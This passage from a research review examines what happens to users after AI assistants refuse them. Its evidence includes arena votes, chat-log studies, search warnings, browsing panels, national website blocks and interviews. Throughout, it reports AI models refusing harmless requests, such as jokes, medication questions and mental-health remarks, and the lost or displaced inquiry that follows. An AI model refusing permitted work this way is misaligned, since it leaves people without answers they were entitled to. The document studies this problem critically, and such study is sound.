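| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | not applicable |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer. Both replies responded to the same prompt, so the prompt's riskiness cannot explain this result. The penalty remained after adjusting for the competing models and the length of their replies. Voters were much more tolerant of a hedge than of a refusal.

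Users were slightly more forgiving of ethical refusals when the prompt was clearly risky. These refusals won 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt and 7% when it did not. About 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal were unflagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Longer refusals did better, though this may be because they more often gave a reason or offered an alternative.

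A vote shows which reply a person prefers when both are on the screen. Someone who votes against a refusal has usually just received an answer from the other model, so the refusal may not have kept them from an answer. The drop from 36% to 8% therefore doesn't show that 28% of people left or failed to find an answer. Pasch also removed conversations with more than one prompt, the only ones in which a retry could appear. The votes are good evidence that people dislike ethical refusals more than technical ones, but they don't show what people do with a question after a model refuses it.

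### Refused chats that other log studies leave out

Other researchers who use chat logs often remove refusals before starting their analysis. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations. They found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation.

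A person who leaves without a word after a refusal would be a good example of silent failure. But before drawing their sample, Potts and Sudhof excluded conversations that produced an immediate refusal and no substantive exchange, because they attribute most immediate refusals to invalid input. They also excluded conversations that WildChat's own labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. Refusals are rare enough in WildChat that including them would probably change the overall failure rate very little, but silent failures caused by those refusals are missing from this large study.

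*WildReward* (2026), which turns user reactions in WildChat into a training signal, treats complaints about correct refusals as noise, because developers don't want to teach a model that every annoyed user deserved an answer. This also discards the reactions of people with legitimate questions that the policy forbids answering.

Counting complaints would not fill the gap. Liu and colleagues found that people in both public collections give feedback more often about unsatisfactory answers than about refusals. In Kireyev's classification, people who keep writing complain more often after a refusal. But so few people keep writing that only about one refusal in 100 leads to a complaint without another attempt.

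### Better outcomes from the same logs

Researchers could keep Kireyev's comparison but replace the outcome, most directly with whether the question eventually gets an adequate answer. A judge would read each refused conversation to the end and record whether any later reply supplied what the person asked for, then apply the same standard to similar conversations in which the model answered at once. The difference would estimate how much a refusal reduces the chance of getting an answer within the conversation. This outcome would count people who leave satisfied as successes, but not those who retry five times in vain.

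Judging adequacy is harder than counting messages. Hicke and Tomlinson asked two people whether the assistant had completed the user's task, and the two agreed on 62% of the sampled conversations. GPT-4o-mini matched one of them on 52% and the other on 39%. After reweighting the sample to reflect how common each label was, Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the model would match the two people on 72% and 81% of conversations, but even the remaining disagreement could hide an effect of a few points. A narrower question, such as whether the reply contains the daily limit the person asked for, would probably give more consistent labels.

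Another outcome is whether the person returns to the topic in a later session. This would catch people who open a new chat after a refusal, including the possible retry in the Second World War example. Measuring it requires linking conversations, but LMSYS has no user identifiers. WildChat has scrambled internet addresses, which can split one person who uses several devices or merge several people on one network. WildChat also has few conversations to link, since Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that nearly 95% of its users have only one.

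Karnam and colleagues collected data much better suited to this purpose by asking 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The histories contain 138,231 conversations and 825,672 exchanges, with an average of 714 days between a person's first and last use. If ChatGPT refused only one request in 200, the histories would contain about 4,000 refusals, each with a record of what the person asked over the following weeks.

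The donors all had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the data excludes anyone who gave up on ChatGPT early, perhaps because of refusals. The team also does not share the data and plans to delete it within three years of finishing the project, so outside researchers would need to recruit their own donors. Even then, a return to the topic would be ambiguous. Someone who asks about ibuprofen again a month later may still need the answer they didn't get the first time, or may have a new headache. A judge would have to compare the questions themselves to tell which is more likely.

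A third possible outcome is the breadth of later questions, which might show whether refusals discourage people from asking. Hicke and Tomlinson measure breadth by counting the different purposes and subject areas in each quarter of a person's history. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found a loss of conceptual diversity in WildChat around the release of new model versions.

The breadth of topics people ask about changes for many reasons besides refusals. It fell by about 10% to 30% over the histories of Copilot users, while Karnam and colleagues found that their donors asked ChatGPT about a wider range of topics over time. Comparing refused people before and after the refusal could therefore show a decline or a rise unrelated to it. Researchers need to compare them with people who sent a near-identical prompt and happened to get an answer. They would also need finer categories than Hicke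 and Tomlinson's 30 subject areas, because a person who stops asking about medicines but still asks about exercise might otherwise appear unchanged.

Companies that run assistants are in the best position to do this work. They can link sessions through accounts and re-run their current models on logged prompts to find the true chance of a refusal. They could also follow Hwang and colleagues, who had people judge a sample of search sessions before using behaviour to measure success. But a company's logs cover only its own product, so they don't show whether a person took the question to a search engine or a pharmacist, or gave up.

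## What search logs and browsing records show about the next search

An assistant's logs don't show what a person does after moving to another site. Search companies have studied behavior after a deflection for longer than chatbot makers have, but mostly for searches the companies want to stop. The main example is searches for child sexual abuse material. The whole aim there is to deter the searches, whereas the concern with most assistant refusals is how much legitimate inquiry they also stop.

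### Google's warning message

Google has shown a warning above its results for these searches since 2013, and it also filters the results. Until February 2025, the message in most countries mainly gave instructions for reporting illegal material. Google then introduced a new version in 11 regions, which stresses that the material is illegal and harmful and that seeking it has serious consequences. The new version lists confidential help first, then support for victims and ways to report.

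In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google, used the company's own logs to measure the effect of the change. They sampled 696,653 search sessions from nine of the regions and 371,673 from five European countries where Google filtered the results but showed no warning. Every session included at least one search that Google's classifiers labelled as seeking child sexual abuse material. The team checked whether the person made another such search later in the same session.

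The team used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that got an intervention with the change in a group that did not. In an invented example, the share of sessions with a repeat search falls from 50% to 45% where the message changes, and from 48% to 46.8% elsewhere. The share falls by 5 points in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so the estimated effect of the new message is a drop of 3.8 points.

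The actual estimate was also 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 5.0. When the team used only European countries on both sides, the estimate was 5.6 points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if Google had kept the old message. The data from before the launch showed no sign that this assumption was wrong, but they covered less than four weeks. A third comparison, between languages within the same countries, failed this check, and the team abandoned it.

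The comparison countries had no warning, but the other regions had one both before and after the change. The 3.8 points are therefore the added effect of the new message over the old one, not the effect of having a warning rather than none. Umbach and colleagues cite earlier randomized experiments with decoy websites, in which warnings dissuaded some men from entering. For ethical reasons, those experiments used legal material as a stand-in.

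The logs also don't show whether someone who left Google gave up or continued elsewhere, for example in Tor, a browser that hides its user's location. Someone who resumes the next day would also count as having stopped. The fall in repeat searches is therefore good evidence of less searching on Google within a session, but weaker evidence of less searching overall.

Some people who see the warning are not looking for abuse material. They may be following a news story, trying to report images of themselves, or seeking help for a relative. About five weeks after the launch, police arrested a former politician in Denmark, one of the comparison countries, and searches about the case surged. Umbach and colleagues think many of the people searching about it searched once and left. That would have lowered the repeat rate in the comparison group and made the new message look less effective than it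 was. A similar story in a country with the new message would have made it look more effective.

The redesign moved reporting down the list and added victim support above it, which could have made the right service either harder or easier to find for a victim who wanted to report an image. The study did not separate these victims from other people, so it cannot show whether any of the 3.8 points were lost inquiry.

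Users clicked through to a help service in 0.73% of sessions with the new message, or about 5,000 sessions in the sample. In the United Kingdom, where the old message already included a link to a helpline, the share rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. This suggests that wording and placement matter, although the British figures have no comparison group.

Beyond the Google data, the help services' own records show that website traffic rose immediately in all five countries with suitable daily data, by about one visitor a day in Ireland, six each in Australia and Canada, 33 in the United Kingdom and 58 in Germany. The German figure is very uncertain, and social media campaigns may have contributed to it. A website visit doesn't mean that the person got help, but these counts also miss anyone who noted the phone number and called later.

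### A warning and a chatbot on Pornhub

In the United Kingdom, the pornography site Pornhub has shown a warning for such searches since February 2021. In March 2022 it added reThink, a simple chatbot that directed people to Stop It Now, a confidential helpline run by a charity, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,178,513 sessions over 12 months that triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of them triggered only one.

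In 82% of sessions with a warning, the user made no further such search, though Umbach and colleagues describe this as 82% of warned users. A session here is the activity recorded under one browser cookie on one device, sometimes over weeks. Sessions with a single warning lasted 15 days on average, which is a longer follow-up than Google's. But anyone who used a private window or a second device would appear as a new session, so one person who kept searching could look like several people who stopped.

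The evaluation also had no data from before the warning existed. Some people would have made only one such search anyway, so the 82% does not measure the warning's effect.

The data allow a rough test of the chatbot's added effect. In July 2022, with the chatbot on, 0.080% of searches triggered the warning, compared with 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was temporarily off. The rate was lower with the chatbot on, as expected, but the two months are a year apart and the wording of the warning changed twice in between.

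The evaluation offers some evidence of where people went, because many stayed on the site. In 796,525 sessions, the first recorded action was a search that triggered the warning. In these sessions, people made about 80% fewer searches than in the other warned sessions but opened a similar number of videos. Scanlan and colleagues interpret this as people turning to the site's legal content, but they acknowledge that others may have continued the same search on another site.

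Very few people followed the referral. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website (about one for every 5,700 appearances), and at least 68 calls or chats. Some callers only wanted the helpline to remove the warning from their screen. The phone line's hours may have contributed to the low response, since chatbot use peaked at about 10 p.m. and the line closed at 9 p.m. or earlier.

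These low rates are a poor guide to how many people would ask a pharmacist if an assistant suggested it, because people would feel much less shame and wouldn't fear the police. But the mismatch in opening hours could affect any referral. An assistant could reduce it by checking whether a service is open before recommending it.

### Following people from site to site

Browsing panels can show what happens after a person leaves a site, because their members agree to have visits to many sites recorded. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used a panel of 900 American adults who installed tracking software for March 2025. The researchers, from the Pew Research Center, sorted what people did after each of 91,121 visits to a Google results page into five categories:

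- clicking a source cited in the AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary
- clicking an ordinary search result
- searching Google again
- going to a different site
- ending the browsing session

People ended their session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. They clicked an ordinary result after 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query and for differences between panelists. But the study was observational, so the AI Overviews may not have caused the differences.

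With small changes, the same categories could describe what people do after an assistant refuses, but two details would need more care. The researchers counted a session as over if the person left the browser for five seconds, so someone who left to call a pharmacist would count as having stopped. They also collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what panelists saw in March.

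Google's AI summaries also make displaced inquiry harder to count. If an assistant refuses someone's question and they then find the answer in a summary, they may close the browser without clicking a result, which is known as good abandonment.

A second study, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), suggests whose search habits change when an assistant can do more. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Using only desktop data, the study compared two groups of American households: 945 that had already used ChatGPT without an account, and 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT.

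ChatGPT use rose after the change, with no detectable overall effect on searches with Google, Bing and Yahoo. But households that had made fewer than about 18.5 searches a week made 3.71 fewer searches a week, a drop of 35.8%. Households that had searched more made an estimated 2.88 more searches a week, though that increase could be due to chance.

The size of the fall is somewhat uncertain because recorded ChatGPT use in the low-search households rose by only about one session every nine weeks, which seems too little to replace almost four searches a week. Web access may have let ChatGPT answer more questions in sessions that would have happened anyway. The records also include few conversations by people without accounts, so the true increase in use could be larger.

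If low-search households increasingly bring their questions to ChatGPT, they may have a weaker fallback when it refuses. This is an inference, because Shi and colleagues had no record of prompts or replies and so could not see refusals. Earlier data offer some indirect support. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study of 2,041 people who began using chatbots in the first year after ChatGPT's release. Their use of search engines fell by 21.7%, starting about 20 weeks after they adopted a chatbot. Searches containing question words fell sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady.

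There is also good reason to doubt the inference, because the low-search households had averaged about ten searches a week, and a fall of 3.71 would still leave them with six or seven. People who prefer ChatGPT when it answers may easily return to Google when it doesn't. A direct test would compare how often light and heavy users of search engines find an answer after a refusal.

### Searches that would have happened anyway

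At least one panel already links chats to browsing. In *The New Shape of Search* (2026), Iannelli and Ai of the company Scrunch AI used records from people in the United States and Britain who had agreed to share their activity on assistants' websites, search engines and other sites.

A search followed within 30 minutes of the last recorded assistant message in 19.1% of sessions, and within an hour in 26.8%. Averaged across users, 34.1% of sessions with an assistant involved no other website. Iannelli and Ai stress that visiting no other website does not mean the person got what they needed. They did not use the text of conversations, so their figures do not separate refusals from answers.

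Web activity came before the first assistant message in 51.9% of sessions, again averaged across users. Some people whom the assistant refuses may therefore have already tried a search engine. If so, looking elsewhere is less likely to help them than to help someone who asked the assistant first.

A search soon after a refusal may also have nothing to do with it. Someone planning a trip might open several hotel pages, ask an assistant about a neighbourhood, and then run three searches they would have made anyway. In a companion paper, *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (2026), Iannelli and Ai tested for this by examining moments when people were similarly busy but no assistant had replied. Searching also rose after these moments compared with ordinary times of day, and the rise was 76% as large as the one after real replies. The test covered only replies that followed recent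 browsing, about 4.5% of all replies.

Counting every search after a refusal as displaced inquiry would therefore overstate how many people take their question elsewhere. A better method is to compare people who were refused with people who were answered, matching them on similar requests and equal activity in the previous half hour. Even that may not be enough, because in Iannelli and Ai's simulations, matching on recent activity could still produce a false effect when the timing of events depended on something the matching left out. The available checks often failed to reveal the problem.

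### A linked design for assistants

To measure lost and displaced inquiry from real refusals, researchers would need to know what the assistant replied, where the person went next, and when they got an adequate answer. No study described here recorded all three, but a panel could.

| Step | What to record | How to limit the data |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | Type of reply, broad topic and time | Label the text on the person's own device and do not upload it |
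| The next steps | Retries, other assistants, searches and sites visited | Keep the site's name but not the full page address |
| The answer | Whether it was adequate, where it came from and when | Ask the person, and review only pages they choose to share |

The software should distinguish refusals from referrals, hedges and partial compliance. It should also cover phones, since Iannelli and Ai's data did not include assistants' mobile apps. For each refusal, researchers would find similar requests that the assistant answered. The software could send the refused request to the same model several more times to measure the chance of a refusal, as Athey and colleagues propose.

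Part of the browser software already exists. In *SearchLog*, He, Xia and colleagues (2026) built an extension that records searches, page visits and the AI summaries on Google and Bing, so it would capture an answer that someone read without clicking. But they designed it for laboratory sessions, and it does not yet record conversations with chatbots.

Browsing records alone cannot show that an answer was adequate. Someone with a toothache who visits the NHS website might find the paracetamol dose or land on the wrong page. Researchers could ask participants a few days later whether they found what they needed, including from a pharmacist or a relative. Asking sooner might remind participants of the question and prompt them to resume searching. Experts could check some of the answers, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

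Researchers could then plot the share of people who have an adequate answer over time after the reply, with one curve for answered requests and another for refused ones. The gap between the curves at the end of the follow-up period is the net loss. The area between them also includes the delay in getting an adequate answer.

Suppose, using the invented figures from the earlier worked example, that 85% of answered people have what they need after one minute. Among refused people, 30% succeed after three minutes by retrying, and another 35% after ten minutes by going elsewhere. After an hour, the gap is 20 percentage points. The area between the curves over that hour is 15.6 extra minutes without an answer per refused person. Of these, 11.8 minutes come from answers that never arrive and 3.8 from delay. Researchers should report the two parts separately because the first keeps growing with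 the length of the follow-up.

A panel of 900 regular users who each sent five requests a day would produce 135,000 requests in 30 days, including 1,350 refusals if assistants refused 1%. By the earlier calculation, about 900 people in each group would be enough to detect a drop from 85% to 80%. A reliable study would still need a larger panel or several more months, because a few people would probably account for many of the refusals, and some refused requests would have no good match among the answered ones.

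Privacy is a greater obstacle than the software. Refused questions are often about health, sex, drugs or crime, and even a topic label followed by the name of a website can reveal a lot. To protect participants, He and colleagues advise researchers to tell them what is collected and when recording starts and stops, to collect only what the study needs, and to explain how people can withdraw or have their data deleted. Iannelli and Ai scrambled user identifiers and kept no conversation text or full page addresses, but they did not seek a separate ethics review. A panel that records refusals should have one, let people pause the recording, ask for separate consent to the chat and browsing records, and break the link between the two sets of records once the follow-up ends. The researchers would also need a plan for responding to signs that a participant was in danger.

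People with harmful intentions would be unlikely to join such a panel, or would use another device for their harmful questions. Researchers could therefore use the panel to estimate how much refusals burden legitimate askers, but not how much harmful inquiry refusals deter.

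## What happened when a source of answers was withdrawn

No study of assistant refusals described so far follows people for months. Longer records exist for cases where a government blocks a website or a company leaves a country. These events cut off a whole service or class of news, while an assistant may refuse one question and answer the next, so the results apply only partly to refusals.

### Beijing students and blocked news

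China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign news sites, including the New York Times. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people can get past it. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already used software to bypass the firewall. They randomly chose about two thirds of the others and gave them free use of a fast bypass tool for 18 months.

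About two thirds of the students, with and without the tool, also received four months of encouragement. For the first two months, they got newsletters about blocked news sites and how their coverage differed from China's. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding the answer on the front page of the Times's Chinese edition.

Free access alone had almost no effect on news reading. Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it, whereas 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated that within a week. The unencouraged students who actively used the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

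The newsletters didn't change this, but the quizzes raised reading of the Times to 5.6 minutes a week among encouraged students who had activated the tool. After the payments stopped, students with access and encouragement, including those who never activated the tool, still averaged 3.4 minutes a week more than students with access alone. That is a small amount of time, but paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. Students read more in weeks when the Times covered more events that Chinese outlets left out. At the end, 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep the tool.

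The reading also affected what students knew and believed. In a quiz on seven recent events that Chinese media had censored, students with access and encouragement answered 0.9 more questions correctly. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale, and they expected China's economy to grow more slowly. However, their forecasts of American growth became less accurate. About 24% of the original sample missed the final survey, but the share was similar across groups.

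### How a long block could reduce demand

Randomly chosen students, similar to those in the access-only group, kept reading once they had tried the Times, and they learned things they would otherwise have missed. A researcher who estimated the harm of censorship from the access-only group's visits to foreign news sites would have concluded that it did those students almost no harm. A count of attempts leaves out people who would value an answer but don't know it is worth looking for.

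Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. Before the experiment, students who already bypassed the firewall expected to learn more from it than other students, and the encouraged students raised their own estimates after reading it. Fear of the government seems a weaker explanation, because a payment of $2.50 would probably not overcome serious fear. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang suggested that growing up with a blocked internet could have kept demand low.

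The claim that the block had lowered demand is an inference. The experiment lifted a block for people who had lived with one for years, and it had no comparison group that had grown up without one. Many people with an open internet also ignore foreign news. Participants may have kept reading out of habit, or because they had already made the one-time effort of getting used to an unfamiliar site. The evidence that a period of exposure can raise demand is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the block had lowered it.

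If refusals work the same way, someone whose assistant has always declined questions about drug interactions may never learn how useful a good answer would be, and may stop asking. If the developer later let the assistant answer these questions, few users might ask them at first, and the developer might wrongly conclude that nobody had wanted the answers. To check, the developer could show a random group of users examples of questions the assistant now answers and see whether they later ask more of their own.

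The effect is probably weaker for many refused questions than for foreign news. Someone with a toothache has a reason to ask about paracetamol even if no assistant has ever answered such a question, and a pharmacist or a website may show them what a good answer looks like. Students in Beijing had no comparable problem that gave them a reason to read the Times, and Chinese news may have seemed good enough.

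### Inventors without Google

Google closed its Chinese search site in 2010, and China blocked the company's services in June 2014. Researchers have used both events to study whether losing a search tool affects what people invent.

Kong, Lin and colleagues found in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* that after the 2010 withdrawal, the quantity and quality of innovation had a large and lasting fall at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge. These firms also cited fewer foreign patents, and citations come closer to measuring inquiry than the number of inventions does. The fall was greater for firms with fewer other sources of foreign information.

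The main weakness is that the affected firms already differed from the others. Firms that depend on foreign knowledge may also depend on foreign customers or partners, and other changes around 2010 could have hurt them more than firms focused on China. The effect was larger where alternatives were scarce, which makes the loss of Google a more convincing cause, but those firms could have had other disadvantages too.

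In a 2020 paper, Zheng and Wang compared US patent filings by inventors in China with similar filings from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, before and after the 2014 block. After the block, inventors in China drew on knowledge closer to what they already knew, and the economic value of their inventions fell. The effect was smaller for inventors with larger networks of collaborators, who could perhaps ask a colleague instead.

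The main weakness of this difference-in-differences comparison is that a change in Chinese research policy, or in the kinds of inventions firms chose to patent abroad, could have caused the same shift. The sample also includes only inventions that reached the American patent office, so it misses projects people abandoned because they couldn't find what they needed.

Zheng and Wang point out that the knowledge was still online. In their view, Google had helped inventors find and absorb unfamiliar material, and without it they kept to what was more familiar. This resembles displaced inquiry, since a refused question could have the same result if the person takes it to a search engine without knowing the right terms. But inventors lost Google for every search over several years, and a single refusal is unlikely to measurably affect anyone's inventions.

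### Three analyses of Italy's ChatGPT ban

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. Researchers used GitHub, a site where people store and share code, to measure the effect on programmers because its public projects record each contribution.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the first results less than three weeks into the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced it with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for much longer.

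| Analysis | Comparison countries | Period | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Up to five working days after the ban | Software releases fell by about 50% for two days among programmers who listed an organization, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | No reliable change in overall output; a rise of about 8% among less experienced programmers |
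| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban and four weeks after | Output fell by 6.4% and learning of new programming languages by 8.4%; knowledge sharing rose by 9.6% when access returned |

The 50% fall in releases, or finished versions of software, is the most striking figure but the least reliable. Releases are rare, and the daily chance that a programmer published one fell by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.4%. Three broader measures of activity showed no reliable change, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no organization. The 2024 analysis, which covered over 36,000 programmers rather than about 8,000, found no general drop in output.

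Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other open tasks) during the ban. But less experienced programmers produced slightly more, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't easily correct, or that it had simply distracted them. If so, losing the assistant helped some of its users, and the lost-inquiry formula gives a negative loss in such cases.

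Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, whose output suffered most from losing access. They argue that four days is too short because programmers plan, write, test and revise over longer cycles. Those longer cycles could explain why a loss takes time to appear, but not why beginners initially did better.

Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the gap between the two overall estimates. The 95% interval around the 2024 estimate runs from about a 4% fall in output to a 9% rise, which excludes a fall of 6.4%. But the studies defined output differently, and Kreitmeir and Raschky counted only whether a programmer had produced anything on a given day. The longer study can detect slower effects, but it also gives unrelated differences between Italy and the comparison countries more time to develop.

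Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. The 2023 paper found that searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a connection appear to come from another country, rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale on the first working day, then fell back over the next three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret the fall as a sign that people had found a way back to ChatGPT, but searches would also fall if people gave up. Use of Tor bridges, a harder-to-block way into the Tor network, was about 9% higher over the week. Some programmers may not have needed a VPN, because the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

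The ban shows how users may respond in the first few days after losing a service, but people have different options after a refusal. Italians could use a VPN to get the same service back, whereas someone whose question an assistant refuses has to change the question or accept an answer from another source. GitHub also records finished work, so a programmer who spent an extra hour finding an answer might look unaffected. Researchers could apply similar methods to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 that ended in July 2026, perhaps by comparing people who relied on it with users of other companies' models.

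### When a block draws attention

Blocking something can also make people more determined to see it. In April 2016, some of the students in the Beijing experiment noticed that China had blocked *The Economist* after it criticized the country's leaders. Chen and Yang found that these students then spent significantly more time reading it.

China's block of Instagram in September 2014 had a related effect on a much larger scale. In an interview with Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, the political scientist Molly Roberts described research she did with Will Hobbs on how people got around the block. Based on posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of people using Instagram each day fell to about 53% of its level before the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

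The software people used to get around the Instagram block also opened other blocked sites, and the number of new Twitter accounts in China rose sharply that day. Most of the new users followed entertainers and athletes, but within days some were discussing the protests taking place in Hong Kong. Views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia also rose. The block reduced Instagram use but led some people to information they had not been looking for.

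The protests, rather than the block, could have drawn people to Twitter and Wikipedia. However, the protests had begun three days before the block, and Twitter use jumped on the day of the block but did not jump in Hong Kong. The 53% figure is less certain. People who kept using Instagram but stopped sharing their location would look as if they had left, and people who share their location may be unusually committed users.

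An assistant's refusal could have a similar side effect if it leads someone to install a less restricted model and use it for other questions. Switching models would count as a successful substitution for the original question, but the first developer might have had good reason to refuse some of the later ones. No study described here has measured this effect.

Roberts also told Stanford CIS that small obstacles can greatly affect what people read because most internet users are impatient, but that obvious censorship can draw attention to what it hides. By the same reasoning, an open refusal would send more people to another source than partial compliance would.

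### Reading less when nothing is blocked

People can also stop looking for information that remains freely available. In June 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed extensive online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. A chilling effect occurs when fear of consequences discourages people from doing something lawful.

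Penney studied 48 English-language articles matching terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views fell by about 19% after the revelations, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. The article on Hamas distorted the trend because its views soared during two conflicts in Gaza. Without it, Penney estimated an immediate drop of about 24%, followed by a monthly decline where views had previously been growing. When the article was included, the immediate drop was larger but the trend did not reliably change, so the evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding it.

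Total traffic to English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that month. To separate the two changes, Penney compared 30 of the most privacy-sensitive terrorism articles with articles on other subjects. Views fell by 26% for the terrorism articles, by 19% or 7% for articles about domestic security agencies, depending on the model, and by 2% for articles about infrastructure. Only the drop for terrorism articles was statistically significant.

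This supports a chilling effect, but its size is uncertain. Penney estimated the change for each group separately, and finding a significant drop in one group but not in another does not establish that the two changes differ. The gap between the terrorism and security articles is 7 percentage points in the first model and about 18 in the second. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations, which would make the later drop look larger. Page views cannot show whether people who stopped reading the articles found the information elsewhere.

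Nobody refused these readers anything, so any loss came from questions they decided not to pursue. An assistant could have the same effect if its refusals make people feel watched or accused. But fear of a government is a stronger deterrent than an awkward reply from a chatbot, so Penney's figures should not be used to predict how many questions a refusal discourages.

### Why some people replaced what they had lost

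The Italian programmers and the Beijing students reacted in nearly opposite ways. Many Italians were looking for a way around the ban on the first working day, while almost half of the students given access without encouragement never turned the tool on. The two groups differed in three respects that could each explain this:

- **Substitutes:** A VPN gave Italians the same ChatGPT they had used the week before, and other coding tools were still available. For the students, Chinese news was an easy substitute that left out the censored events, so they could feel informed without it.
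- **Duration:** Italy's ban lasted four weeks and interrupted recent habits. The firewall had been in place since 2003, for much of the students' lives.
- **Motivation:** The programmers had work to finish and knew what ChatGPT could do for it. The students had little immediate use for foreign news and doubted that it would tell them much.

Because all three differ at once, the comparison cannot show which matters most. The Google studies provide some evidence about the first, since firms with fewer alternatives and inventors with fewer collaborators lost more, and the Instagram block provides some about the third, since the people who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block. The effects cannot be ranked by size across studies because the studies measured different outcomes, such as coding output, which fell 6.4%, and page views, which fell 24%.

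A person with a toothache who gets an open refusal and knows the NHS website is more like the programmers. Someone who relies on one assistant and repeatedly gets vague answers about a subject they hardly know is closer to the students. The substitution rate could therefore be high after a first refusal and fall after repeated refusals on the same topic. The comparison of linked chat histories proposed earlier could test this if it included enough people with several refusals on the same topic.

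## What refused users say they did next

Chat logs, browsing records and website blocks show some of what people did when they couldn't get an answer, but seldom why. People's own accounts can explain why and reveal things that leave no record, such as feeling ashamed or asking a relative. Most of these accounts come from small groups of people who chose to speak, so they can show what may happen after a refusal but not how often.

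### Refusals in mental health conversations

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users reported a refusal, which the team defined to include deflections.

They divide the experience into five phases:

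1. The person forms expectations. One man had read newspaper articles about people who talk to chatbots, and came to think of ChatGPT as a possible friend.
2. Something the person writes triggers a refusal, often by mistake in the users' view. A man over 65 remarked that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice.
3. The person reads the refusal and draws conclusions from its wording. One woman felt ashamed because the message implied that she had raised something inappropriate.
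4. The assistant may refer the person elsewhere.
5. The person decides what to do next, including whether to keep using the assistant.

The woman who felt ashamed still preferred an open refusal to a change of subject, because she could tell when a chatbot was deflecting. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment gave higher ratings to replies that hid their omissions, but they saw each reply only once, whereas she had used chatbots long enough to recognize the stock phrases.

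In the interviews, the man who saw ChatGPT as a friend said he was angry and sad when it told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right and wished he had listened sooner. A woman was discussing the ritual use of a prayer with ChatGPT when it told her it couldn't break curses. After refusals like this she moved to Gemini, which gave her some guidance, though not as deep as she wanted. A younger man who had wanted help during an online conflict came to accept that the response was meant to be safe, but he "still felt like nobody could help me."

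These seem to be a successful referral, a displaced inquiry and possibly a lost one.

The survey suggests that people expect refusals to have a better psychological effect in the long term than in the short term. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, users and professionals together rated the long-term effect at 4.07 and the short-term effect at 3.49. But they were rating written scenarios, so the long-term figure is a prediction about someone else. Tang and colleagues also based the scenarios on news stories and social media posts, which made them lean negative.

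### The disagreement about referrals

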